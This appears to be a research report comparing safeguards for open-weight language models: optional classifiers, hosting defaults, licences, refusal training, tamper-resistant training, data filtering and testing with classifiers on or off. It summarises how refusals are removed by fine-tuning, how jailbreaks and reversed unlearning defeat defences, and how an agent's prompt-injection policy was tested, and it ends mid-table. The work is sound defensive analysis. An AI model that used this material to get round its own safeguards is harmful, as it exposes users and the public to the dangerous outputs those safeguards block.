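Casper and colleagues seem to reach a harsher verdict. They say external filters could be "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models", but leave them out of their list of 16 open technical problems. The paper covers only safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models, meaning those that are applicable to open-weight releases and not trivial to disable. They give filters for harmful outputs as an example that fails this test, and add that closed models use such filters too, so they are not specific to open weights.

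This exclusion sets the scope of a research agenda and doesn't imply that classifiers are worthless. Casper and colleagues say that the strategies they leave out may still be crucial. They also leave out general safety fine-tuning that isn't designed to resist tampering, which includes most ordinary refusal training. A rater who cited the exclusion as grounds for giving classifiers no credit would have to give ordinary refusal training none either, or explain the difference. The test is whether a safeguard holds up against someone who has the weights, and several trained-in safeguards fail it, as Llama Guard does.

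"Trivial to disable" also applies only to people who hold the weights, such as a malicious user with a private copy. Customers of a hosted service can't disable a filter unless the host lets them, and accidental victims don't want to disable it. Protection for both groups depends on the deployer's willingness to install the filter and keep it running.

These two statements should not count as independent confirmation of each other, since four of the paper's authors list the Institute as an affiliation. Their shared point is still hard to dispute, because a program can't enforce anything on a computer whose owner doesn't run it.

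### The argument for shared tools

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety started from the needs of deployers instead. Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. In their write-up of the results, François and colleagues argue that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. They say the debate over open models focuses on people with bad intentions and often overlooks casual abuse, premature deployments and the mistakes of well-meaning developers, which they believe account for many of today's most pressing risks.

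Shared tools suit those problems. A start-up without a safety team can use a classifier that a large company spent months building, and can adapt it to its own product. François and colleagues compare this with cybersecurity and quote a US government agency's view that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get tools anyway.

The comparison is imperfect because companies may have less reason to use safety classifiers than network security tools. A company that neglects its network security often becomes the victim itself, while one that leaves out a safety classifier may pass most of the harm on to other people. François and colleagues partly recognise this, saying that where regulation is absent or unsettled, fear of reputational damage is often a key motive for adding safeguards. That motive is much weaker for an anonymous website than for a well-known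 brand.

The Convening and the UK AI Security Institute more or less agree on what a filter can do, but differ over which harms deserve attention. François and colleagues limited their work to unintentional harm and to misuse by people with little skill, and set aside attacks by motivated, experienced adversaries.

ROOST makes a broader claim for gpt-oss-safeguard, which it calls a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. Permanence is usually considered a danger of open weights, because a developer can't recall a harmful model, but it is an advantage in a safety tool. A forum that depended on gpt-oss-safeguard could keep using it even if OpenAI lost interest in it.

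This kind of benefit can reach people who have never used an OpenAI model, such as members of a small forum whose moderators use the classifier to find posts about self-harm. François and colleagues also describe developers who use classifiers "offline", away from live traffic, to clean training data or assemble test sets, so a published classifier may indirectly improve the safeguards inside someone else's model.

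But catching more harmful posts by humans on a forum does not make gpt-oss any safer. Raters would need to decide whether to score the benefit to the wider ecosystem, the reduction in a particular model's risk, or both. ROOST was OpenAI's partner in the release, and Camille François is ROOST's founding president, so both versions of the argument come from people with a stake in shared tools. Neither version includes a count of the small platforms that have adopted the tools.

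### What surveys show about adoption

François and colleagues describe the use of safety classifiers as widespread in most chat applications. They give no figure, and chat applications include those built on closed models, which usually come with filters. A company that moves from a closed model to an open one has to notice that those filters are missing.

Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build software on existing AI models, and seven of them filtered inputs or outputs. One used Llama Guard to check the model's replies, another used filters to detect inappropriate content, and a third used simple text patterns to remove private information, which is not a safety classifier in the sense used here. The sample is small and far from random. Thirteen of the interviewees came from 667 people contacted through Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the other five came from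 the researchers' own network. Even if the sample were random, seven out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 64%.

The researchers' follow-up survey of 86 practitioners could have produced a better figure, but it didn't ask about filtering. To keep the survey short, they asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and slightly fewer than half had mentioned filtering.

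Eight of the 18 interviewees relied on the companies that supply models to follow good safety practice. That is reasonable for a closed model whose developer runs the filters. With an open-weight model, it can leave nobody running them, because the developer may be relying on the deployer, as Meta does with Muse Glimmer.

Larger surveys cover the difficulties of deploying open models, but not how often deployers leave out classifiers. *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey by the research firm SlashData and Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Among those who used open models, 51% ran one in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Their most common difficulties included deployment and scaling, maintenance, and the cost of infrastructure. A classifier makes each of these a little worse because it is another model to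 host, scale and update.

In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, about their practices. They received 110 responses. Respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10, and better guardrails came third among the improvements they wanted, after better safety evaluations and automated red-teaming. They may have used the existing guardrails and found them inadequate, or looked at them and decided not to use them.

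Deployers who leave out a classifier may still use other protections, so a low adoption rate for classifiers wouldn't prove that they do nothing. The investment firm Amplify Partners (2026) surveyed AI engineers and found that human approval was one of the two most common guardrails for agents. For an agent that can delete files, a person who checks each deletion may be more useful than a chat classifier.

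### Hosting platforms' default settings

When customers don't decide whether to use a classifier, the hosting platform's default applies. The defaults of two large platforms differ between products and have changed over time.

| Where the model runs | Default | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, serverless | Microsoft's own filter is on | Switch it off |
| Microsoft, managed compute | No filter | Add one separately |
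| Google Cloud, Llama 3.2 | Llama Guard is on | Switch it off |
| Google Cloud, Llama 4 | No Llama Guard | Run Llama Guard separately |

The Microsoft rows describe the older "classic" version of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. With a serverless deployment, Microsoft runs the model and the customer pays for use. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains that a filter in these deployments checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks anything of medium severity or above. The customer can turn the filter off with a toggle, and it doesn't apply if the customer connects to the model through a programming interface other than the one Microsoft intended. Someone could easily do that without meaning to remove a safeguard.

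With managed compute, the customer rents dedicated machines to run the model. Microsoft requires this option for custom models and models from Hugging Face's collection, and lists content filtering as unavailable for it. A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads the result therefore starts without a filter.

Google Cloud once had Llama Guard on by default. *3 ways to use the new Multimodal Llama 3.2 on Vertex AI*, a guide on Google's developer forum, told customers that Llama Guard checked all predictions from the hosted Llama 3.2 model. With Llama 4, Google Cloud noted that the hosted version did not use Llama Guard, "unlike previous versions". Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models* says that customers who want it have to deploy it themselves and send it their prompts and responses. The same page says that Llama Guard accepts only one image, at the start of the prompt,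 and at most 128,000 tokens of context, whereas hosted Llama 4 accepts three images and much longer texts. This difference may be why Google Cloud stopped using Llama Guard by default.

Google Cloud customers who upgraded from Llama 3.2 to Llama 4 and changed nothing else lost the Llama Guard filter. Google Cloud's current instructions, *Request Llama predictions*, cover only the two Llama 4 models, and the sample request has no setting for Llama Guard. One of the world's largest hosts therefore serves Llama 4 without the classifier that Meta recommends for it.

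### Licences and running costs

A developer can try to raise adoption by contract. Black Forest Labs (2026) says it supplies filters with its open-weight models and releases the most capable ones under licences that require filters while the model is running. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* let deployers choose between maintaining content filters and having outputs reviewed before distribution. According to the FLUX.1 Kontext card, the company may approach known deployers at random to verify that they have filters or manual review in place.

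The word "known" matters because Black Forest Labs can't inspect deployers it doesn't know about. These terms should raise adoption among businesses that want to keep their licence. They don't stop malicious users with private copies, who presumably don't care about breaching the terms.

Other licences require less. Under the NVIDIA Open Model License, users lose their rights if they disable a guardrail "contained in the Model" without substituting a similar one. A separate classifier is probably not contained in the model, so the clause wouldn't require anyone to install one. NVIDIA (2026) has since introduced a permissive agreement, and the older terms may not cover its recent models. Gemma 4's licence requires no filter.

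Cost discourages deployers from using classifiers. Most guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to answer at a usable speed, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). On an ordinary processor, a check takes seconds. Microsoft may bill separately for filtering on its serverless deployments, and if the filter blocks a prompt, the customer pays for both the check and the call to the model. In Amplify Partners' survey, 40% of respondents said cost regularly shaped how ambitiously they used AI, and another 36% said it sometimes did.

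Using a classifier also takes staff time. François and colleagues call the lack of thorough guidance a major hurdle to adoption and propose a practical "cookbook" for developers. Without a standard way to test filters, each deployer has to evaluate them itself, in its own languages. When the traffic changes, both the main model and the classifier may need retraining. A large company has the staff for this, but a two-person start-up might reasonably skip it to work on something its customers will notice.

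### Why download counts don't help

Hugging Face publishes download counts, but these may be a poor substitute for adoption figures. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, but warn that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track.

A download can represent almost any amount of use. A company whose servers fetch a fresh copy each time they start may generate thousands of downloads for one service. Another company may download the weights once and serve a million people. A hobbyist may download a model, try it for an evening and never use it again. Customers of a hosting platform use the model without downloading anything.

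Classifier downloads are harder still to interpret because people use classifiers for many other purposes. Researchers download them to compare them with their own. François and colleagues list a safety benchmark built on Llama Guard and suggest that a developer might use a small Llama Guard on live traffic and the largest ShieldGemma offline. Forum moderators may run gpt-oss-safeguard without any chatbot. Even a perfect count of active copies would not show which ones were used with an open-weight model, or whether the deployer's software acted on their outputs.

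Dividing a classifier's downloads by a model's downloads therefore doesn't produce an adoption rate. Nobody appears to have published one for Llama Guard or any other classifier used with open-weight models. Hosting platforms could provide part of this data by publishing the share of their open-weight traffic that passes through a filter, though that would leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

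### A rough estimate of the reduction in harm

Even without good data, a simple formula can show which quantities matter:

$$\text{reduction} = s \times a \times r$$

Here s is the share of a model's harm that passes through cooperative deployers, who don't want to produce the harm and would leave a working filter in place. The adoption rate among those deployers is a, and r is the classifier's recall on harmful requests that the model itself would have answered.

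If s = 0.8, a = 0.5 and r = 0.8 for ordinary abuse, such as harassment or crude requests for dangerous instructions, then 800 of every 1,000 harmful answers that the model would otherwise give pass through cooperative deployers. A classifier screens half of those 800 and stops 320, which reduces the total by 32%.

For determined attackers, s is much smaller because most of them would run private copies or find a host that doesn't care about misuse. With s = 0.05 and the other inputs unchanged, 50 of the 1,000 answers pass through cooperative deployers, 25 of those go through a classifier, and the classifier stops 20, or 2% of the total.

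All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured s, and it can't be calculated from Gao and colleagues' incident counts, because they don't separate private copies from hosted services and they give a minor incident the same weight as a fatal one. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Scenario | s | a | r | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abuse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 32% |
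| Ordinary abuse, with a classifier that shares the model's blind spots | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 16% |
| Determined attackers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Determined attackers, with full adoption | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 | 4% |

The reduction can never exceed s, so even a perfect classifier at every cooperative deployer would prevent only 5% of the harm from determined attackers. Better classifiers and higher adoption are worth pursuing for ordinary abuse, but they can't do much about people who avoid cooperative deployers.

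Because r counts only the harmful requests that the model would have answered, it will often be lower than the recall in published tests. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 70 of them on its own. The classifier flags 80 of the 100, so its recall is 80%. But if 68 of those flags fall on requests that the model would have refused anyway, the classifier catches only 12 of the other 30, and r is 0.4. Such overlap is a real concern because blunt requests are the easiest for both the model and the classifier to recognise. Checking replies as well as prompts may help.

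The adoption rate should be the share of harmful traffic that goes through a classifier, not the share of companies that have one. A single large host with a classifier can matter more than a thousand small deployers without one. But abusers may move from hosts with good classifiers to hosts without them, so the average harmful request may be less likely to go through one than the average request.

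The formula also counts every blocked request as harm prevented, although some blocked users will get their answer elsewhere. If a quarter of all blocked users do, the 32% falls to 24%. Nearly all determined attackers would try again, which could bring their 2% close to zero.

Preventing 2% of the harm from determined attackers can still be important if that harm is very large. With the original inputs, classifiers would prevent as much harm from these attackers as from ordinary abuse if the attackers caused 16 times as much harm in total. Someone who expects open-weight models to contribute to a mass-casualty attack may think the real ratio is far higher. But the 2% figure assumes a recall of 0.8 against people trying to evade the classifier, on subjects that the published tests barely cover.

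Finally, the formula estimates the effect of running classifiers, and releasing a new one may add only slightly to that effect. If 40% of the relevant traffic would have gone through somebody else's classifier anyway, and a new release raises the figure to 50%, the effect of the release is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 6.4% of ordinary abuse, assuming the new classifier is no more accurate than the old ones. Crediting Llama Guard with the full effect was more reasonable in 2023, when deployers had few alternatives to download. A company that releases a similar classifier now, when several good ones are already free, probably adds much less.

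## Are safeguards trained into the weights harder to remove?

A deployer who never installs a classifier still gets whatever safeguards the developer trained into the model. The UK AI Security Institute says that such defences "cannot be easily separated from the model itself". However, anyone who holds a model's weights can modify the weights, and the effort needed to remove a safeguard this way, called its tamper resistance, varies widely.

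The three main ways to build in a safeguard are to train the model to refuse harmful requests, train it in ways designed to resist tampering, and remove hazardous material from the training data. Four questions help compare these with an optional classifier: whether the safeguard is present when a deployer does nothing, how hard it is to remove, whether one person can remove it for others, and what protection remains afterward.

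### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Refusal training does not remove the knowledge a model would need to answer harmful requests. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the safety research organisation FAR.AI measured how much more dangerous models become without refusals. They tested Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion, with their safeguards intact and again after removing them.

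The tests measured knowledge and compliance separately. The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Its questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, the team had a language model write openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, used Llama Guard to discard those it classified as safe, and counted how often each model complied with the remaining 283. Multiplying accuracy by the compliance rate gives a rough score for what the team calls "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the rise in this score when the safeguards are removed.

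The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests with safeguards intact, and with up to 95% after the safeguards were removed. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

These figures show why the gap widens with size. If every model complied with 5% of dangerous requests before its refusals were removed and 95% after, the smallest Llama's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest one's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look about equally safe until someone removes the refusals, and then the larger one is much more dangerous because it knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen models.

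The score is only a proxy for danger and probably overstates it. WMDP-Bio has four options per question, so a model with no relevant knowledge that always complied would still score about 0.25 by guessing. A model that answers exam questions well may also give poor instructions for making a weapon. But these flaws affect the scores both before and after safeguard removal, and they can't explain a jump in compliance from 5% to 95%.

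Removing refusals took little computation at any model size, although the 405-billion-parameter model needed extra engineering work. An attacker also doesn't have to accept a worse model, because one removal method left the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions about the same. Another lowered it by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.

Refusal training also varies in strength before anyone tampers with it. Llama-3.3-70B complied with dangerous requests far more often than the other Llamas, even with its safeguards intact. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored the harmfulness of models' answers from 0 to 1, and one unmodified Mistral chat model scored 0.64. Users can also get around refusals without changing the weights. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites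 developers' tests in which attackers given ten attempts at a malicious prompt succeeded about half the time.

### Refusals can wear away by accident

Deployers often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main accident risks of open weights. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful with little loss of ability.

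For example, a company might fine-tune a model on 1,000 of its old customer-service conversations. The conversations contain nothing dangerous, and the company tests only whether the model handles refunds better. The model may now answer some requests that it used to refuse, and the company's test would not detect this.

A classifier has an advantage over refusal training when a company fine-tunes its chatbot. Llama Guard is a separate model, so fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change it, and a company that already runs it still has the same filter. The filter may even block more than it did before, because the chatbot now answers blunt requests it used to refuse.

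A classifier is also easier to update. If someone finds a new way past the refusals, the developer can train and publish a better model, but Tse and colleagues point out that the fix only works where downstream developers adopt it. A company that has already fine-tuned the old version would have to fine-tune the new one too. Replacing a classifier, or editing the policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard, doesn't require changing the main model, but the company still has to hear about the problem and act on it.

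### Training designed to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Some simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Others, known as unlearning, are meant to suppress hazardous knowledge the model has already acquired.

One measure of a defence is how many steps of fine-tuning it survives, where a step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples. When independent researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best survive only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

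Part of the discrepancy comes from how hard the testers try. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model with defences added by other researchers. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without greatly reducing its general ability. All 21 models became highly harmful. The team also tested some defences against a deliberately weakened attack, and one of them, after careful tuning, removed most of the added harm. The same defence did almost nothing against the full-strength attack. A developer's own figure for tamper resistance is therefore a poor guide unless someone else has tried to defeat the safeguard.

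Defences can also damage the model. After the worst attack, one of the five defended Llamas was somewhat less harmful than the others. But even before any attack, it scored less than half as high as the undefended model on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Few companies would release a model like that. Most of the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though early results at 32 and 70 billion were similar.

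Some of these methods may still help careless deployers. Another defended Llama did no better than the ordinary version against deliberate attacks, but its harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. A company that fine-tunes on customer-service conversations would benefit a little without having to install anything.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

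A model can't output information it never learned, even if its refusals fail. An attacker would first have to teach the model that information, which should take more work than extracting information it had already learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might concern dangerous biology. In one version, they removed every document the list flagged, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in part of the data, so that they removed fewer harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

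The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the hazardous subjects, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. The UK AI Security Institute repeats the tenfold figure in its guidance, but its staff helped to write the study, so the guidance is not independent evidence.

The filtered models were also better at resisting accidental loss of their safeguards. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, they showed no gain in hazardous knowledge, whereas circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working.

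O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per card. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The computing power required is unlikely to stop anyone who is already able to fine-tune a model.

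The training material may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of 24,453 documents that other researchers had assembled as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Building that set and its companion tests cost more than $200,000. An attacker who wanted dangerous material might need money and expert help, and an attacker with that much expertise has less need of a chatbot. But nobody knows how much material an attack requires, so this obstacle could be much smaller than it looks.

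### What filtering doesn't prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web and read what they find. Circuit breaking helped when the text was supplied, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence held when testers also modified the weights.

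The weakness may be less serious than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, the user probably could too. A knowledgeable model might still help by choosing better searches and spotting errors, as a human expert would. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. To help with a pathogen, a model needs specific facts that appear in a small share of its training documents, whereas it needs no special facts to write an insult. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. Filtering can even make it harder to train a model to refuse correctly in the filtered area, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*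 (2026).

Data filtering and classifiers cover rather different harms. Filtering is most promising for specialised scientific knowledge, where published tests of classifiers are most limited. It does little about harassment and hate speech, which classifiers handle best.

Raters also have trouble finding out what a developer has filtered out of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes basic filtering as common among the leading labs, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had published precise details of what it removed or how it checked that the filtering worked. The results may vary too. Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Outsiders can download and test a published classifier, but they can judge data filtering only by probing the finished model.

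### Newer results from 2026

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the apparent advantage of filtering can disappear or even reverse. Removing information therefore does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to restore it. Their attacks lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000. Still, the tenfold advantage of filtering now seems to depend on the attack.

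In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) tried to strengthen filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They first removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, at regular intervals during training, they pushed the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could.

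For the largest model, filtering alone raised the number of tokens required to about 100,000, roughly the length of one short book. Adding suppression raised it to about 2.1 million, or perhaps fifteen long books. The gain from adding suppression grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Unlearning applied after training required only about 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering alone.

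But a determined attacker could easily collect fifteen books' worth of papers on an ordinary medical subject. The method also caused the models to lose some knowledge of general biology along with the medicine, so a developer who used it on virology might end up with a model that is less useful to vaccine researchers.

The figure of 100,000 tokens for filtering alone probably differs from the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues reported mostly because the tests were different. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes it better at predicting their text long before it can answer hard questions about their contents. The subjects and model sizes also differ. Until researchers agree on a measure, a claim that a safeguard survives a given number of steps or tokens means little unless it specifies the test.

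### One person can remove a safeguard for everyone

How hard a safeguard is to remove matters less if only one person has to remove it. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users who can't modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. They argue that the groups matter most in combination, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for ordinary users to download.

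Tse and colleagues say the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, so few people can tamper with them. Sharing modified copies weakens this protection. If a team spends $20,000 removing the safeguards from such a model and 10,000 people download the modified copy, the cost is $2 per person, and the people who download it need no more skill than it takes to run the original. They do need hardware that can run it, which for the largest models still excludes most home users.

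Anyone who removes a safeguard from a model's weights can share the modified weights. This includes data filtering, which someone can undo by teaching the model the missing material. Filtering makes the first removal harder, and perhaps fewer people will attempt it, but it doesn't slow the copying afterward. Hosting platforms can take down modified models, though Casper and colleagues say platforms can struggle to identify the ones that break their rules.

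People who run a model privately have no classifier to remove, and when a host stops running one by default, as Google Cloud did with Llama Guard, the change affects only that host's customers. But once someone removes the safeguards trained into a model's weights, copies of the altered weights can spread to any number of hosts and home computers, and nobody can recall them.

### How the safeguards compare

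| Safeguard | Present if the deployer does nothing? | Cost of removal | Can one person remove it for others? | What survives removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, in chat versions | Low | Yes, by sharing modified weights | The model's knowledge, with few refusals |
| Tamper-resistant training | Yes, if the developer used it | Low: several hundred steps at best in independent tests | Yes, in the same way | Usually little protection |
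| Data filtering | Yes, in every version | Probably higher, and may require hazardous data | Yes, in the same way | Perhaps some gaps in knowledge |
| Optional classifier | No, unless a host or app includes it | Nothing for a private user; a host's customers can't remove it | Only for one service's customers | All the safeguards in the weights |

Data filtering also covers any "pre-trained" version that a developer releases, because it takes place before refusal training.

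Tse and colleagues write that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". The claim is too strong for hosted services, some of which run filters by default, but closer to the truth for someone who downloads the weights.

Figures from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* give a rough idea of how much the default matters. Suppose 100 blunt requests for help with biological weapons reach a Llama model that refuses 95 of them. If a careless deployer uses the official copy and installs nothing, the refusal training stops those 95. The optional classifier stops none, however accurate it is, because it isn't running. If the deployer is a capable attacker who has removed the refusals, the model might refuse 5, and the classifier again stops none.

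| Who runs the model | Requests stopped by refusal training | Requests stopped by an optional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Careless deployer with the official copy | 95 | 0 |
| Capable attacker with a stripped copy | 5 | 0 |

Refusal training therefore protects much better than an optional classifier when the deployer is careless, but almost no better when the attacker is capable. Most people fall between these two cases. A careless deployer who fine-tunes the model may lose some of the 95 refusals. Someone with bad intentions and no technical skill will get 95 refusals from the official copy and about 5 from a stripped one, so the protection depends on how hard that person looks for a stripped copy.

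A careful deployer can run a classifier on top of the refusal training. The classifier may catch the five requests that the model would have answered, as well as cleverly worded requests, which get past the refusals more often. That the classifier was optional matters little for these deployers.

With capable attackers, the more important difference is between data filtering and all other safeguards. They can skip a classifier with no effort and remove refusals with very little, but they may need time, expertise and hazardous documents to teach a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. The amount of time needed is in dispute after the results of Rosati and colleagues, and the evidence comes from models far smaller than Muse Spark Open.

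## Should an open-weight model be tested with its classifier on or off?

An open-weight model can get very different safety scores depending on whether the tester runs a classifier with it. The score with the classifier off describes the model as someone would run it after downloading only the weights. If the tester turns the classifier on, the score describes a service that runs the same classifier with the same settings.

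Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 700 and answers 300, and a classifier would block 200 of those answers. The violation rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is 30% with the classifier off and 10% with it on. Both figures are correct, but the 10% doesn't apply to anyone who runs the model without the classifier.

The tester also needs harmless requests to measure the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or the classifier blocks.

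### Llama 3 with and without Llama Guard 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tested the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, alone and with Llama Guard 3 checking the prompts, the replies or both. The table shows how violations and false refusals changed relative to the model alone in five of the eight languages tested.

| Language | Prompt check (violations / false refusals) | Reply check | Both checks |
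|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% / +95% | −75% / +25% | −86% / +102% |
| German | −57% / +32% | −60% / +14% | −77% / +37% |
| Hindi | −54% / +60% | −54% / +14% | −71% / +62% |
| Thai | −43% / +37% | −39% / +8% | −51% / +39% |
| Italian | −34% / +27% | −34% / +5% | −48% / +29% |

In English, checking replies prevented about as many violations as checking prompts, but added only about a quarter as many false refusals. Suppose the model alone answers 4% of harmful prompts and refuses 4% of harmless ones. A reply check changes these rates to 1% and 5%, and adding a prompt check changes them to about 0.6% and 8.1%. Many deployers would reasonably skip the prompt check because, for every 1,000 prompts of each kind, it stops four or five more harmful answers but turns away 31 more harmless requests.

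Meta also broke down the English results by type of harm, though these figures probably rest on very few examples. Violations involving hate fell by 36% with the prompt check, 82% with the reply check and 91% with both, which would match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11. For indiscriminate weapons, the category that includes biological weapons, the change was 0% in all three setups. The classifier may have missed every violation, or Llama 3 alone may have produced none. Either way, the test gives no evidence that Llama Guard 3 reduces this risk.

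To compare like with like, Meta tested Llama 3 with its Llama Guard classifier against two competitors' hosted systems, and Llama 3 alone against an open model that Meta ran on its own machines. With the classifier, Llama 3 was at least as safe as the hosted systems. Without it, Llama 3 had far fewer violations than the open model but more false refusals. Outsiders can't reproduce these results because Meta used internal test sets and did not name the competitors.

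### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its risk control system

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and also runs the model as a service. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the service's two-step "risk control system". Software first compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3's review determines whether the service retracts the conversation. People who download R1's weights don't get this system.

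DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions on risky subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. It then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. Jailbreaks are instructions designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and rejections. In the table, the share of safe answers is 100% minus the shares of unsafe answers and rejections.

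| Setup | Unsafe answers | Rejections | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| R1 alone, with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1 with risk control and jailbreaks | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

R1's rank in the jailbreak test depends on whether its risk control is on. R1 gave unsafe answers 4.3% of the time with risk control, the lowest rate among the companies compared, and 85.9% without it, the highest of any model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 26.2% of the time and GPT-4o 30.4%. DeepSeek notes that the scores for other companies' models include any filters those companies run. The 4.3% figure is therefore the right one for comparing DeepSeek's service with another company's, while someone planning to run R1 on a private server needs the 85.9% figure.

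Because all the questions touch on risky subjects and many deserve a rejection, the rejection rate here is not a false refusal rate. Still, the share of safe answers to the plain questions fell by five percentage points, so the risk control system replaced some good answers as well as bad ones. DeepSeek prefers a safe answer that explains the risk over a bare rejection. It did not measure how often the system rejects ordinary harmless requests, which a deployer would most want to know before copying the system.

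The gap was also large on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where R1 scored 35.0 for safety on its own and 89.3 with risk control. DeepSeek counted a filter's automatic refusals as safe responses. It found that R1 did badly mainly on questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", so much of the 54-point gap may come from requests like these rather than dangerous ones.

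DeepSeek advises companies that build services on R1 to add a review system like its own, and it published the full review prompt. Companies can copy the prompt for free, but DeepSeek's system runs it on V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so most small companies would need a cheaper model to do the reviewing.

### The closest match from 2026

Few model reports from 2026 seem to give results both with and without a classifier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November with its first open-weight model, comes closest, but its paired results are for a written instruction instead of a classifier.

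Reflection tested for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Mirror, Reflection's software for running agents, includes a short policy that tells the model to ignore any instructions in such material. Reflection ran 11 open models in Mirror with and without the policy. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four of the models.

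| Model | First test, without → with policy | Second test, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | 3.6% → 0.0% |
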